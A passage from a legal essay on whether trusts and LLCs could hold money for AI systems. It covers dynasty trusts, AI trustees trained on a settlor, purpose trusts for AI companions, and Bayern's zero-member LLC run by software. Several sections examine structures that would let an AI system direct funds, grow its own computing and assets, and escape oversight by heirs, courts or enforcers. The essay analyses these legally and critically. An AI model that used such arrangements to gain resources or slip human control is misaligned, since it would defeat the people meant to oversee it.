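Several of these periods are technically deadlines for interests to vest, but lawyers commonly treat them as limits on how long a trust can last. Dukeminier and Krier describe most of the rules, and Sitkoff and Schanzenbach give Nevada's.

Settlors can easily avoid the stricter treatment of land. A settlor who owns a farm can transfer it to an LLC and put the LLC membership interest in the trust. That interest counts as personal property, so in Michigan or Delaware the trust can have the longer period even if its only asset is an LLC that owns only land.

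Abolishing the rule against perpetuities probably also removes the limit on accumulating income, which would let a dynasty trust reinvest its income for as long as it lasts. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach note that Delaware, Illinois and South Dakota have legislated on this point. The answer is less clear in other states, but the common law allowed income to accumulate for the same period as the rule against perpetuities, so a state that extends the perpetuities period should have extended the accumulation period too.

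Some state constitutions forbid perpetuities, so it is unclear whether those states' legislatures can allow perpetual trusts. Nevada's voters refused to remove the ban from their constitution in 2002, and the legislature later adopted the 365-year limit. Arizona's constitution provides that "no law shall be enacted permitting any perpetuity or entailment in the state". An entailment passes property down a family line for ever, with each heir holding it only for life. In 2018 State Senator Olivia Cajero Bedford asked Arizona Attorney General Mark Brnovich whether the state's trust law complied with the constitution. He advised that two parts of it were probably unconstitutional.

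Arizona adopted a 500-year perpetuity period in 2008. Brnovich reasoned that the people who wrote the state constitution used "perpetuity" in its common law sense, so the legislature could adjust the traditional period but not abandon it. Arizona's earlier 90-year limit was acceptable because it roughly matched what the old formula produced in practice, but the 500-year limit is more than four centuries longer.

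The other part, from 1998, allowed trusts with no time limit if the trustee could sell the assets and somebody alive at the start had an unlimited power to end the interest. Brnovich compared these trusts to entailments, because each generation receives income for life and then the income passes to the next. The trustee can exchange a farm for shares, but the fund remains tied to the family. He also thought that the power to end the trust did not solve the problem, since the person holding it might never use it.

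North Carolina's constitution declares perpetuities "contrary to the genius of a free state", but the state's Court of Appeals upheld perpetual trusts in *Brown Brothers Harriman Trust Co. v. Benson* (2010). The court read the clause as a ban on unreasonable restraints on selling property, and the trustee's powers meant the property could still be sold. Brnovich answered that Arizona's clause is a direct order to the legislature and mentions entailments by name.

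The North Carolina court has the stronger argument if the only purpose of a ban is to keep property on the market. Dukeminier and Krier agree that a trustee's power of sale achieves that purpose. But Brnovich relied on a second purpose, preventing concentrations of wealth in family dynasties, which a power of sale does not serve. His opinion is also only advisory and did not repeal the statute. Even if a court struck the statute down, an Arizona family could still appoint a trustee in South Dakota.

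Congress could reduce demand for perpetual trusts more than any single state could, by ending the tax exemption after a fixed number of years or generations, wherever the trust was. That would remove the main reason for creating perpetual trusts without making them illegal.

### What a dynasty trust lacks as a vehicle for AI

A South Dakota dynasty trust has no end date and probably no limit on accumulation, but it is hard to use for holding an AI system's money because it is a private trust whose beneficiaries must be legal persons. In practice, they are the settlor's descendants.

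In a typical example from Dukeminier and Krier, the settlor's daughter receives the income for life. The fund then divides into a share for each of her children, and the shares keep dividing with each generation. To keep the trust flexible, each person who receives income also has the power to give the capital of their share to other family members. The daughter could therefore end the trust by giving the whole fund to her children outright. A settlor who hoped the money would support an AI system for centuries would need every generation to leave that power unused.

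If the settlor left the power out, repeal of the rule would make the trust harder to end. Ending a trust by agreement requires the consent of every beneficiary, and a perpetual trust may always have unborn beneficiaries who cannot consent. The living beneficiaries would have to ask a court to change or end the trust, and would probably need to show a reason beyond wanting the money.

They could still sue for breach of trust. A trustee who spent a dynasty trust's income on computing for a favourite AI model, and gave the family nothing in return, would be taking money that belonged to them in equity. The family would have the same motive to sue as Thellusson's children did. South Dakota's secrecy rules might keep the trust out of public view, but they would not remove the trustee's duties.

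A settlor could try naming a company as the beneficiary and having it run the AI system. The people who control the company could enforce the trust or agree to end it. Whether the money reached the AI system would depend on those people and on whether the company had any human owners.

### An AI trained on the settlor

A different proposal would give an AI system power over a trust without making it a beneficiary. Steve Murphy and David Hirsch, lawyers at the US firm McGuireWoods, suggest training a model on a settlor's emails, journals, social media posts and answers to hypothetical questions, so that it can decide as the settlor would have. Murphy calls this a settlor-trained AI trustee in *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?* (2025).

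Murphy illustrates the need for a trained model with two old disputes. Beryl Buck left a fortune to help needy people in one California county. It grew so much after her death that the trustees wanted to spend some of it elsewhere, and the courts had to work out what she would have wanted. The newspaper owner Joseph Pulitzer told his family to keep publishing *The World* for reasons higher than profit, and his trustees and the courts had to decide what to do when it started losing money. Murphy suggests that the trustees could have asked a trained model what Buck and Pulitzer would have wanted.

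They would have had no way to check the answer. A model's predictions are easiest to trust on questions that resemble its training data, and these disputes arose because the settlor had not foreseen what happened. Pulitzer's papers would have shown that he loved the newspaper, but perhaps not how large a loss he would accept. The model would still have answered, and the family might have found its answer harder to argue with than a judge's guess because it would have been written in Pulitzer's style.

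Murphy accepts that software cannot be a trustee under current law, so he proposes appointing an LLC as trustee. A human would manage the LLC, and its operating agreement, the contract that sets its internal rules, would require the manager to follow the model's directions. He also describes milder versions in which the model advises a human trustee or shares decisions with one.

Murphy presents the human manager as a safeguard against the model's mistakes. But the manager can correct those mistakes only if allowed to refuse the model's directions, and that power would give the manager the final say. Trust law would push the manager towards refusing, because the LLC would owe the usual duties to the beneficiaries, who could sue it for carrying out a harmful instruction. The arrangement therefore gives the model less control than the operating agreement suggests, at least while the beneficiaries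 are paying attention. He adds that if the settlor keeps too much control through the model, the trust might be included in the settlor's taxable estate, which would defeat the main purpose of most dynasty trusts.

Murphy's proposal also affects the reasons for having a time limit. Judges originally let a father control property during the lives of people he knew, because he could judge their abilities, and for a short time afterwards. He could know nothing about people who had not been born. A model that keeps receiving information could assess a great-great-grandchild in 2150, which weakens that reason for a limit if its judgment is any good. But the proposal strengthens the other objection to dead-hand control. Lewis Simes, a leading defender of the rule in the 1950s, argued that each generation should have its turn to decide what happens to the wealth it enjoys, and under the proposal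 the first generation would never stop deciding. Dukeminier and Krier report that several scholars find Simes's idea of a fair balance between generations too vague to settle anything, and many heirs might well prefer a protected income to outright ownership. But a human trustee who does not imitate their ancestor could protect those heirs equally well.

The human beneficiaries would get the money under this scheme, but the AI system would have a large say in how to invest it and when to pay it out, and that control could matter a great deal. Dukeminier and Krier saw no evidence in 2003 that private trusts gave trustees undue economic power, and noted that trustees invested only a small fraction of all risk capital. But thousands of trusts that relied on a few similar models might act more alike than trusts with separate human trustees, even if each model had learned from a different settlor.

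The system would benefit only if the trust spent money on it. The trustee could pay for the model's computing as a cost of running the trust, just as it pays an accountant, but the family could object if the bill was more than the service was worth to them. A settlor who wanted the fund's purpose to be the system's upkeep would need a trust with no beneficiaries.

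## Purpose trusts, from Leona Helmsley's dog to AI companions

A purpose trust has no beneficiary, so a settlor can leave money for the upkeep of an AI system without giving any human a right to it. For a long time, American courts allowed at most an "honorary" trust, which the trustee was free to carry out but had no duty to. *The Oregon Stewardship Trust* (Gary, 2025) explains that if the trustee refused or took too long, the people entitled to the settlor's estate could go to court and get the money. Some judges struck down these gifts even when the trustee was willing.

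Many states have since passed statutes that make purpose trusts enforceable. These statutes are usually based on the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that each state can adopt with its own changes. Section 408 covers trusts for animals, and section 409 covers trusts for other noncharitable purposes.

### The model statute

Under section 408, the settlor can name an enforcer, and a court can appoint one if the settlor does not. Anyone with an interest in the animal's welfare can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer. According to the code's official comments, which the Kansas Judicial Council reprints, the enforcer receives the notices a beneficiary would and can consent to changes as a beneficiary could. The trust ends when the last animal it covers dies. The animals must be alive or conceived during the settlor's lifetime, so the trust cannot support an endless line of descendants.

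An AI system is not an animal, and Delaware's pet trust statute, reproduced in the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Trust for care of an animal*, excludes plants and inanimate objects. A trust for an AI system therefore has to rely on section 409 or a similar statute. The drafters of section 409 mostly had in mind graves and gifts to whatever good causes the trustee might choose, but they did not restrict it to those. The section also provides for someone to enforce the trust. Because a general purpose has no natural end, the drafters allowed enforcement for only 21 years, the same limit the duration rule sets when the settlor names no life. They put the number in brackets to show that states could choose another, and Oregon chose 90.

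Both sections also let a court release any property that it finds the trust doesn't need for its purpose. This surplus goes to whoever the settlor named to receive it. If the settlor named nobody, it goes back to the settlor or, if the settlor has died, to the people who inherit under the will or as heirs. Kansas changed "must" to "may" in this rule, which seems to leave its judges some choice about where the surplus goes.

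The excess-property power lets a judge shrink an extravagant trust instead of striking it down. Gary traces it to an older rule against capricious purposes, under which courts refused to enforce trusts to destroy a house, publish worthless writings or exhibit worthless art. The *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law, treats a purpose as acceptable if it satisfies a desire that many people have and the amount "is not unreasonably large".

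### How Trouble lost $10 million

The best-known cut of this kind involved Trouble, a Maltese owned by the New York hotelier Leona Helmsley, who died in August 2007 with a fortune of about $4 billion. According to The Seattle Times' *Helmsley wills her dog $12 million* (2007), she left $12 million in trust for the dog, more than any relative received, and disinherited two grandchildren. She also set aside $3 million for the perpetual care of the mausoleum where she, her husband and the dog were to lie.

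In 2008 Judge Renee Roth reduced the dog's trust to $2 million and sent the other $10 million to Helmsley's charitable foundation. She based the cut on figures from the dog's carer, Carl Lekic, who put the dog's costs at $190,000 a year. CBS News' *Leona Helmsley's Dog Loses $10 Million* lists $100,000 for security, a $60,000 fee for Lekic, $8,000 for grooming, up to $18,000 for medical care and $1,200 for food. At that rate $2 million would last about ten and a half years even if it earned nothing. According to The Week's *Gossip*, Lekic said it would cover ten years, twice the dog's life expectancy.

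Nobody seems to have argued that the dog should keep the $12 million. The Real Deal's *Judge reduces inheritance for Helmsley's dog* (2008) reports that the trustees themselves asked for the reduction. It accompanied a settlement that gave several million dollars each to the two disinherited grandchildren, who had claimed that Helmsley was not mentally fit to make a will. ABA Journal's *Judge Cuts $10M from Leona Helmsley's $12M Bequest to Dog* reports that the state Attorney General's office, which oversees charities, approved the deal. Gary cites the case as a use of section 408, although New York had not adopted the code and had its own pet trust statute with a similar power.

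The cut depended partly on the dog's age. At a return of 4 per cent after inflation, a trust would need $4.75 million to pay $190,000 a year for ever, so a court could have released $7.25 million even if Trouble had been expected to live for ever. It could release the other $2.75 million only because a nine-year-old Maltese had a short remaining life expectancy. An AI system has no life expectancy, so a court applying the same test would have to assume that the costs might continue for as long as the law allowed the trust to last.

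### States without a time limit

In Delaware, a purpose trust could last for ever. Under section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code, a trust is valid if it has a declared purpose "that is not impossible of attainment". The Delaware Code's *Rule Against Perpetuities; Powers of Appointment; Rule Against Accumulations* removes the common law limits on how long a purpose trust can last and allows the trustee to accumulate income without limit. The state's 110-year limit on land still applies, though a trustee can avoid it by holding a data centre through a company. Delaware also left out the excess-property power.

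Other states have kept some of the limits.

| Law | Longest duration | Can a court release a surplus? |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Trust Code, section 408 | Life of the last animal | Yes |
| Uniform Trust Code, section 409 | 21 years, unless the state chooses another period | Yes |
| Oregon, most purpose trusts | 90 years | Yes |
| Oregon, trusts that hold a business | No limit | No |
| South Dakota | No limit | Yes, if the fund substantially exceeds the need |
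| Delaware | No limit, except for land held directly | No |

South Dakota law exempts purpose trusts from the rule against perpetuities, the accumulation rule and the duration rule. Judges can still reduce a fund that is much too large, though they should first let it run for a reasonable period. But the trustee does not have to file reports or accounts unless a court demands them, so the people who would receive a surplus may not know that there is one.

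The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13*, which took effect in August 2025, also lets the settlor limit who can sue by giving the enforcer or another person exclusive standing to enforce the trust. Someone with a particular interest in the purpose can normally ask the Court of Chancery to appoint or remove an enforcer, but the settlor can take that right away. The settlor can also free the enforcer from the duties of a fiduciary, someone who must act loyally for the purpose instead of for personal gain.

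A settlor who used all these options could choose a friend as enforcer, relieve the friend of any duty of loyalty and bar everyone else from going to court. Morris's worry that an enforcer might join the trustee in stealing the fund is more serious then, because there may be no one else with standing to stop them. Changing the trust out of court also requires the enforcer's written consent or written statement of no objection.

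If the last enforcer dies or resigns and the trust document does not provide for a successor, the Court of Chancery can appoint one. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026) describes a newer procedure that lets beneficiaries fill vacancies, including an enforcer's. This is little help to a trust with no beneficiaries, so the court would probably still have to appoint the new enforcer. Someone would first have to tell the court about the vacancy, which the trustee might not want to do.

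The trustee and the enforcer must both be legal persons, but either can be a company. The people who ordinarily run those companies need not make the decisions themselves. FFI Practitioner's *The Fiduciary Vacuum* reports that 47 states let a settlor appoint an outside "trust director" to control particular functions, such as investment. In many of those states, the director need not be a fiduciary, and the trustee is not liable for following the director's instructions. A director who always accepted an AI system's advice could in effect let the system manage the fund that paid for it.

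### Control of a company through a purpose trust

Businesses now use purpose trusts in a way that the drafters of section 409 did not plan for. The outdoor clothing company Patagonia is the largest well-known example. In September 2022 the family of its founder, Yvon Chouinard, transferred all the voting stock, 2 per cent of the total, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust and the other 98 per cent, which carries no votes, to a nonprofit called the Holdfast Collective. Fortune (2022) put the company's value at about $3 billion.

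The trust exists to protect Patagonia's values. It has the right to approve who sits on the board and any change to the company's charter, including its stated purpose. Chouinard says in *Earth is now our only shareholder* (2022) that the trust ensures the company's commitment to its purpose "forever". Each year the company reinvests what it needs and pays the remaining profit to the Holdfast Collective. In *Kicking off its next 50 years* (2022), Patagonia expected to pay about $100 million a year.

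Chouinard presented the change as giving the company away. A second article in Fortune (2022) objects that the family gave away the profits and kept control, and the company's documents support this reading. Family members guide the trust, choose its leadership and sit on the company's board. So the arrangement does not yet show how a purpose trust behaves once everyone who knew the founder is gone.

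It does show how little property such a trust needs. With 2 per cent of a $3 billion company, or $60 million, the trust controls the rest. A judge with the power to release surplus property would struggle to find any of the voting shares unnecessary, since the trust's purpose is to control the company. The company also decides how much profit to keep, and no accumulation rule limits what it reinvests. A settlor could use the same design for a company that operates an AI system, with the trust holding the voting shares while the wealth stays in the company.

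Organically Grown Company, an Oregon produce distributor with about 200 employees, set up a purpose trust in 2018 so that its founders could retire without selling to an outsider. Its lawyers chose Delaware because Oregon law limited purpose trusts to 90 years and let courts remove property that exceeded what the purpose required. The managers could have argued that the business needed all of its assets, but they did not want to depend on a judge agreeing. In 2019 Oregon responded with the stewardship trust, which Gary helped draft. It is a perpetual purpose trust that can be used only to hold a business.

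Oregon's version requires more supervision than Delaware's. It needs a committee of at least three people, who vote the company's shares, as well as a trustee and an enforcer. All of them are fiduciaries. The committee can remove the enforcer but cannot choose the replacement unless the trust document allows it. At Organically Grown, five groups elect the committee members: employees, farmers, customers, investors and community allies such as nonprofits. Farmers who sell to the company have a reason to notice if the managers neglect its mission. A trust for an AI system could give the system's users a similar role, although the 2019 statute would cover it only if the trust held a business.

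### Crawford's argument about AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person treats as a friend or partner, and some owners may want theirs to keep running after they die. The law professor Bridget Crawford (*Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, June 2026) thinks the law most likely already permits trusts to maintain such companions forever, as it permits trusts for pets and for cryopreserved human remains.

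Crawford's conclusion rests on her argument that the beneficiary principle was only ever a device for enforcement, which made sure that somebody with a legal claim was watching the trustee. Judges and scholars sometimes treat the principle as expressing a deeper idea, that trusts exist for the good of human beings. Sir William Grant's complaint about the bishop's trust in 1804 fits Crawford's account, since he objected that nobody could ask the court to enforce it. If the principle was only about enforcement, an enforcer can do the same job as a beneficiary. Crawford therefore sees the spread of purpose trusts as a systematic response to real shortcomings in the old rule, and she describes AI companions as a limiting case of it.

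She is right about Delaware, where the wording of the statute seems to allow such a trust. Keeping a chatbot running is possible, and the trust needs no beneficiary or end date. Under an unmodified section 409, the trust would be valid but enforceable for only 21 years, so it would be wrong to call it perpetual. In England, which has no general statute allowing purpose trusts, it would probably fail altogether.

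Crawford criticizes this result. Drawing on feminist legal theory and on work about law and economic power, she argues that trust law has moved from protecting beneficiaries to carrying out the settlor's wishes. In her view, this displaces people who would have had rights, gives trustees too much discretion and raises questions about who gets society's wealth. She proposes to reclassify and rename purpose trusts. She would also place heavier fiduciary duties on those who run them, increase oversight, and limit how long they can last and the resources a settlor can dedicate to them.

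The cap would be a bigger change than the excess-property power. Under the existing power, a judge accepts the settlor's purpose and determines what it costs. If a companion costs $1 million a year to run, the trust can keep enough to pay that for as long as it lasts. A cap would limit the total even if the purpose needed more. Legislators could set it as a fixed sum or a share of the settlor's estate.

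Crawford's remedies are in some tension with her account of the old rule. If the rule was only about enforcement, and enforcers can provide it, it is not obvious why purpose trusts also need time limits and caps. Part of the answer is that enforcers may do the job badly. A second Crawford article, *Fiduciary Governance Without Beneficiaries* (2026), examines recent Delaware law and argues that when proxies enforce a trust, its managers no longer answer to the people it is supposed to serve. But better enforcement only makes the trustee follow the settlor's instructions more faithfully, so the caps have to rest on her other concern, about how much wealth the dead should be able to commit to private projects.

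### What a trust could preserve

Some people may want trusts for their AI companions. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (Cheong, 2026) describes people who wear engagement rings for their AI partners and tell their children about these partners. In 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o, which many users had become attached to, while the company faced eight lawsuits alleging that the model's responses had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. Some users grieved. One had earlier written that they couldn't stop crying after a change to the model led their "AI husband" of ten months to reject their feelings.

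Money from a trust would not have kept GPT-4o available for any of them, because a trustee can pay for a subscription but cannot make a company keep offering a model. To keep a companion running for a century, the trustee would need a copy of the model and the legal right to use it. This is feasible if the developer publishes the model, since the trustee could rent computers to run a copy. If the company withdrew the only copy, the trust's purpose would become impossible, and a trust under the uniform code would end.

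The trust document would also have to define the companion. Cheong explains that most current systems keep their memory outside the model, in stored conversations and summaries that the software feeds back in when needed. The same model with someone else's stored conversations would be a different companion. A careful settlor would tell the trustee to preserve the model, the stored records and the settings, and would say whether the trustee may move the records and settings to a newer model. Without those instructions, an enforcer could hardly tell whether the trustee had kept the companion going or replaced it.

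### The case for letting settlors choose

A defender of settlor freedom can point out that someone who spends $20,000 a year on an AI companion while alive breaks no law, and nobody asks whether the money would do more good elsewhere. American law also generally allows parents to disinherit adult children. Helmsley's grandchildren had no right to a share of her estate, and got their money by challenging her capacity to make a will. It is therefore hard to argue that a trust for a companion deprives such relatives of any right.

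Legislatures have also accepted perpetual trusts for sentimental reasons. A New York statute, *Trusts for cemetery purposes* (New York State Senate, 2014), allows trusts for the perpetual care of private burial plots and treats them as charitable. A bereaved family might get more comfort from talking to a dead man's chatbot than from looking at his well-kept grave. Babcock (2026), in *Private Functional Wildlife Trusts*, goes beyond companions and pets and argues for trusts with wild animals as beneficiaries, because their lives can go well or badly. If AI systems turned out to have lives of that kind, a companion trust would not only carry out the settlor's wishes but also benefit the companion.

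Gary's argument for business trusts is more practical. Founders want to protect jobs and a mission from later owners, who could undo any promise written into an ordinary company's documents. She cites a finding that steward-owned companies, which are controlled by the people who run them, are six times as likely as companies with ordinary owners to survive for more than 40 years. That gap may be due as much to which founders choose the structure as to the structure itself, since founders are unlikely to set up a perpetual trust for a failing business.

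These arguments support allowing the trusts, but they do less to justify Delaware's omission of the excess-property power. The *Restatement* exempts graves from its usual 21-year limit partly because of "the modest commitment of resources involved". Releasing money that the companion does not need would leave its upkeep unaffected, which is all that some settlors care about. Time limits are harder to reconcile with the settlor's wishes because they would end the upkeep itself. Also, a living owner who spends too much on a companion runs short of money for other things and may reconsider, but nobody is in that position after the owner's death.

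### How much an AI system's upkeep would need

An endowment is a fund that pays a continuing cost out of its returns. Suppose running an AI system costs $20,000 a year, payable at the end of each year, and the fund earns 4 per cent after inflation. If the cost stays the same, the fund needs $20,000 divided by 0.04, or $500,000. It earns $20,000 in the first year, pays the bill and is back at $500,000.

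Computing has usually become cheaper over time, so a constant cost may be the wrong assumption. If the cost falls by a fixed proportion each year, the sum needed is

F = C / (r + d)

C is the first year's cost, r is the yearly return after inflation and d is the proportion by which the cost falls each year. If the cost falls by 30 per cent a year, F is $20,000 divided by 0.34, or about $58,800. That fund grows to about $61,200 in the first year and has about $41,200 left after paying the first year's cost, which is 30 per cent less than it started with. The next year's cost is also 30 per cent lower, at $14,000, so the fund and the cost shrink at the same rate and the money never runs out.

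| Assumption about the yearly cost | Sum needed at the start |
|---|---|
| Stays at $20,000 for ever | $500,000 |
| Stays at $20,000, but the trust ends after 21 years | $281,000 |
| Falls by 30 per cent a year for ever | $59,000 |
| Rises by 3 per cent a year for ever | $2,000,000 |

A 21-year limit nearly halves the sum needed when the cost is constant, but makes almost no difference when the cost falls by 30 per cent a year, because the bills after year 21 are tiny. Taxes also matter much more when the cost is constant. Gary notes that trusts reach the top federal income tax rate quickly, and in 2019 they paid 37 per cent on income above $12,750. If tax took a third of the fund's return, the sum needed would rise from $500,000 to $750,000 with a constant cost, but only from about $59,000 to $61,000 with a falling one.

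Labor costs would probably not fall as fast as computing costs. Security and Lekic's fee made up $160,000 of the $190,000 that Trouble cost each year, and a trust for an AI system would have to pay a trustee and perhaps an enforcer. If $5,000 of the $20,000 goes to their fees and that amount stays constant, the fund needs about $169,000, with $125,000 for the fees and $44,000 for the computing. After ten years the computing would cost about $420 a year, while the fees would still be $5,000.

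### Who gets the surplus

Suppose that the settlor expects constant costs and puts in $500,000, but the whole cost then falls by 30 per cent a year. About $441,000 is surplus from the first day. If the trustee keeps the surplus invested, the fund reaches about $655,000 after ten years, when less than $2,000 would cover all future bills. After a century it holds about $22 million in today's money. Without anyone planning it, the upkeep trust has become the kind of accumulation fund that Thellusson and Holdeen wanted.

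Under section 409 a court could release the $441,000. The settlor's heirs would have the best reason to ask for it, if the will and the trust document named nobody else to receive it. The trustee might have a reason to stay quiet, since many trustees charge a percentage of the fund. The company that sold the computing would prefer the trustee to spend the money on a faster service. An enforcer has a duty to see that the system is maintained, but no duty to look after the heirs.

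A settlor could probably keep the money from the heirs even under the uniform code. Under the official comments, the settlor decides where excess funds go, and could direct them to a second purpose trust for another AI system. At $58,800 each, the original $500,000 would support eight systems. The second trust would still be subject to the time limit and the excess-property power.

In Delaware, nobody could ask a court to release the surplus under section 3556. If the settlor had not named someone else, the heirs could receive what was left when the trust ended, but a perpetual trust need never end. They could sue a trustee who stole from the fund only if they had standing, which the settlor could have given to the enforcer alone.

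### If the purpose is growth

The excess-property power works only when a judge can estimate the cost of the purpose. A settlor might tell the trustee to keep the system as capable as the best models on the market. If the cost of doing that rose by 4 per cent a year or more while the fund earned 4 per cent, no finite sum would be enough, and a court could never find a surplus.

A trust to increase the system's computing power and assets as far as possible would have the same effect by design. The purpose could use any amount of money, so even South Dakota's judges would struggle to find that the fund substantially exceeded the need. They could still hold that the purpose was capricious or the amount unreasonably large for what it achieved. But a judge might hesitate to call growth capricious, because most companies pursue it and the *Restatement*'s test is only whether many people share the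 desire.

In a state that has kept section 409's limit, nobody could enforce the trust after 21 years. By then, a fund of $500,000 that reinvested everything at 4 per cent would have grown to about $1.1 million. In Delaware the fund could keep growing, and the enforcer's role would be to make sure it did. A trustee who gave some of the money away would be in breach of trust, and the enforcer could sue to recover it.

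## The zero-member company

Every purpose trust needs a trustee, who may refuse to do what an AI system directs. A company owns its property itself and needs no trustee, but it normally has owners who can take the money out. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that American law already allows a company that has no owners and acts as software determines. He first made the case in 2014 in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*. Bitcoin had made it possible for a program to hold and spend money without a bank, and he proposed an LLC without members as a legal form for such a program.

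His claim is about what the statutes permit. He leaves aside whether they should permit it, and accepts that legislatures could change them.

### Bayern's four steps

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the technique as follows.

1. A person, the founder, files the paperwork for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company will act as a particular piece of software determines.
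3. The founder transfers to the company any equipment the software runs on and any intellectual property rights over it.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

The first step is routine, although lawyers once regarded one-owner companies as a loophole. The second works because an agreement can attach legal consequences to anything a court can verify. Just as a contract can tie a price to a stock index, an operating agreement can commit the company to buying whatever a program selects. The program need not be intelligent, and a simple broker for online storage would do. Bayern argues that an agreement to follow a program's decisions is not too vague to enforce, because courts enforce much vaguer contracts and the founder can add as much detail as necessary.

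After the third step, the company owns the equipment and the money, and the software still owns nothing. A founder who licenses a model from its developer can transfer only the licence, so the developer might still be able to withdraw the model.

*Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, illustrates why somebody might want this with a founder whose aims are similar to those of Brewster Kahle, who founded the Internet Archive in 1996 to store copies of web pages. Such a founder might want an archive to last for ever but not trust future managers to keep it going, and so commit money to software that would run the archive on its own.

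The fourth step is the contested one. A founder who stays on as the only member can normally rewrite the operating agreement and take the profits. But under most LLC statutes, a company dissolves if it goes long enough without members.

### Whether an LLC can survive without members

More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a 2006 model statute, the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Limited Liability Company Act* (2014). Under its current text, a company dissolves after "90 consecutive days during which the company has no members", unless a new member joins in that time. Bayern argues that this is a default rule, which the operating agreement can replace. The text supports him, because its list of provisions that an agreement may not change includes dissolution by a court or by state officials but not the 90-day rule. The official comment on the dissolution section also describes its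 other provisions as default rules. A founder could therefore replace the 90 days with 1,000 years.

In a comment on another section, the drafters note that changing some default rules "would make no sense", and give the example of an agreement under which a dead person remains a member. They do not mention the 90-day rule there, but a judge who disliked the result could still decide that changing that rule makes no sense either.

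Delaware's rule is less helpful to Bayern. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 18-801. Dissolution*, an LLC dissolves "at any time there are no members", with two exceptions. The last member's personal representative can agree to continue the company and to join it or name someone who will. The operating agreement can also specifically provide for a new member to join after the last one has gone. Either must happen within 90 days or another period set by the agreement, and the law backdates the new membership to when the old one ended.

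A Delaware founder can therefore change the deadline for finding a member, but the text offers no way to avoid having to find one. The preceding paragraph, on dissolution by vote, begins with "Unless otherwise provided" in the agreement, but this one does not. Another section of the Delaware Code makes it state policy to give "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract". That policy slightly supports Bayern's argument, but it is a weak reason to read in words that the legislature used in one paragraph and left out of the next.

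The founder could try setting the deadline at 1,000 years. Nobody could be sure whether the company had dissolved until a member joined or the deadline passed, much as nobody knows under the wait-and-see rule whether a gift will prove valid. If someone sued, the company could admit a friendly second company as a member, with membership backdated to the day the founder left.

Bayern relies on New York's statute more heavily than its text justifies. Bayern's *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* presents the statute as explicit permission for a company to exist without members for 180 days or any other period set in its operating agreement. But under the New York State Senate's *Section 701 Dissolution* (2014), that period is a deadline, and the company avoids dissolution only if the last member's legal representative agrees in writing within that time to continue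 the company and to the admission of a new member. This exception to dissolution applies "unless otherwise provided in the operating agreement". Bayern could argue that these words let a founder remove the need for a member altogether, but they are more naturally read as letting the founder remove the exception.

The rules vary in other states. Maryland's 90-day rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, begins "Unless otherwise agreed". In Casemine's *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 7-80-801*, a Colorado company dissolves on the 91st day unless someone has joined, and the provision itself has no wording that lets the founder change this.

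| Law | When the last member leaves | Can the operating agreement let the company continue with no members? |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform act | Dissolves after 90 days | Probably |
| Maryland | Dissolves after 90 days | Probably |
| Delaware | Dissolves unless a new member joins within 90 days | It can extend the deadline, but probably cannot remove the need for a member |
| New York | Dissolves unless a new member joins within 180 days | It can extend the deadline, but removing the need for a member is doubtful |
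| Colorado | Dissolves on the 91st day | Nothing in the provision allows it |

Bayern's argument needs to succeed in only one state, because American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs. A company that is valid in Maryland could therefore buy a building in Colorado.

### Scherer's reading of the statutes

The lawyer Matthew Scherer has argued against Bayern in a series of blog posts and an article. In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), he maintains that a company "ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless". New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", which excludes a company with no members. Bayern answers that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the section on dissolution clearly provides for some companies to go without members for a while.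 If the definition allows a company to go 180 days without members, it cannot be what limits how long the company may do so.

Scherer also argues that under the uniform act either members or managers must run an LLC, so a company with neither is impossible. Bayern points out that the act defines a member-managed company as any company that is not manager-managed. A company with no members or managers would therefore be member-managed under that definition.

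The exchange also covers smaller points. Scherer read the words "him or her" in New York's provision on managers as a sign that legislators wanted humans in ultimate control, although companies have managed other companies in New York for decades. He also relied on a 1934 decision that dissolution completely extinguishes a corporation, but New York's highest court reversed that decision the following year.

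Bayern's argument about definitions is stronger than Scherer's. Scherer may still be right that New York does not allow a permanent zero-member LLC, but because of the wording of the dissolution section. Neither argument about New York settles the question under the uniform act. There, Scherer would have to persuade a court to ignore both the list of fixed provisions and the official comment. The law professor Lynn LoPucki accepts in *Algorithmic Entities* that the technique works, though he regards the companies it would create as dangerous.

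### Whether a court would refuse to enforce it

In addition to his textual points, Scherer argues more broadly that courts would find the result absurd and refuse to allow it. Courts do sometimes reject a literal reading of a statute for that reason. Bayern replies that several statutes already allow companies without members, because lawyers register "shelf" companies for later use before anyone owns them. He admits that those companies serve a more limited purpose. A shelf company is meant to have an owner eventually, so the statutes that allow it are weak evidence that legislators would accept a company that will never have one.

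No court appears to have ruled on a zero-member company. Bayern's 2019 defence of the design cites no such ruling, and he expects any challenge to come only after the company has done a good deal of business. In his example, a robot-run LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot runs the company and sue. Bayern asks what they have lost and what a court could do for them. A court would hardly return the house to the seller and also let the seller keep the money.

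Under the statutes, dissolving a company does not undo its purchases. The person who sold the house to the company keeps the $350,000, and whoever winds up the company sells the house, pays the company's debts and distributes what is left. A judge could therefore rule against the company without undoing its transactions with other people.

Bayern is right that the neighbours would probably have no standing. Under the uniform act only a member can ask a court to dissolve an LLC, and Justia's copy of New York's section 702 (2015) has a similar rule. Delaware allows managers to ask as well. A company with no members and no human or corporate manager has nobody who can use this route.

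But neighbours are unlikely to sue, because they would gain nothing by winning. The founder's children might gain the whole house, so they would have the same reason to sue as the relatives of Thellusson and Franklin did. The children would not have to ask a court to dissolve the company, because they could argue that it had dissolved automatically 90 days after the founder left.

### Where the assets go

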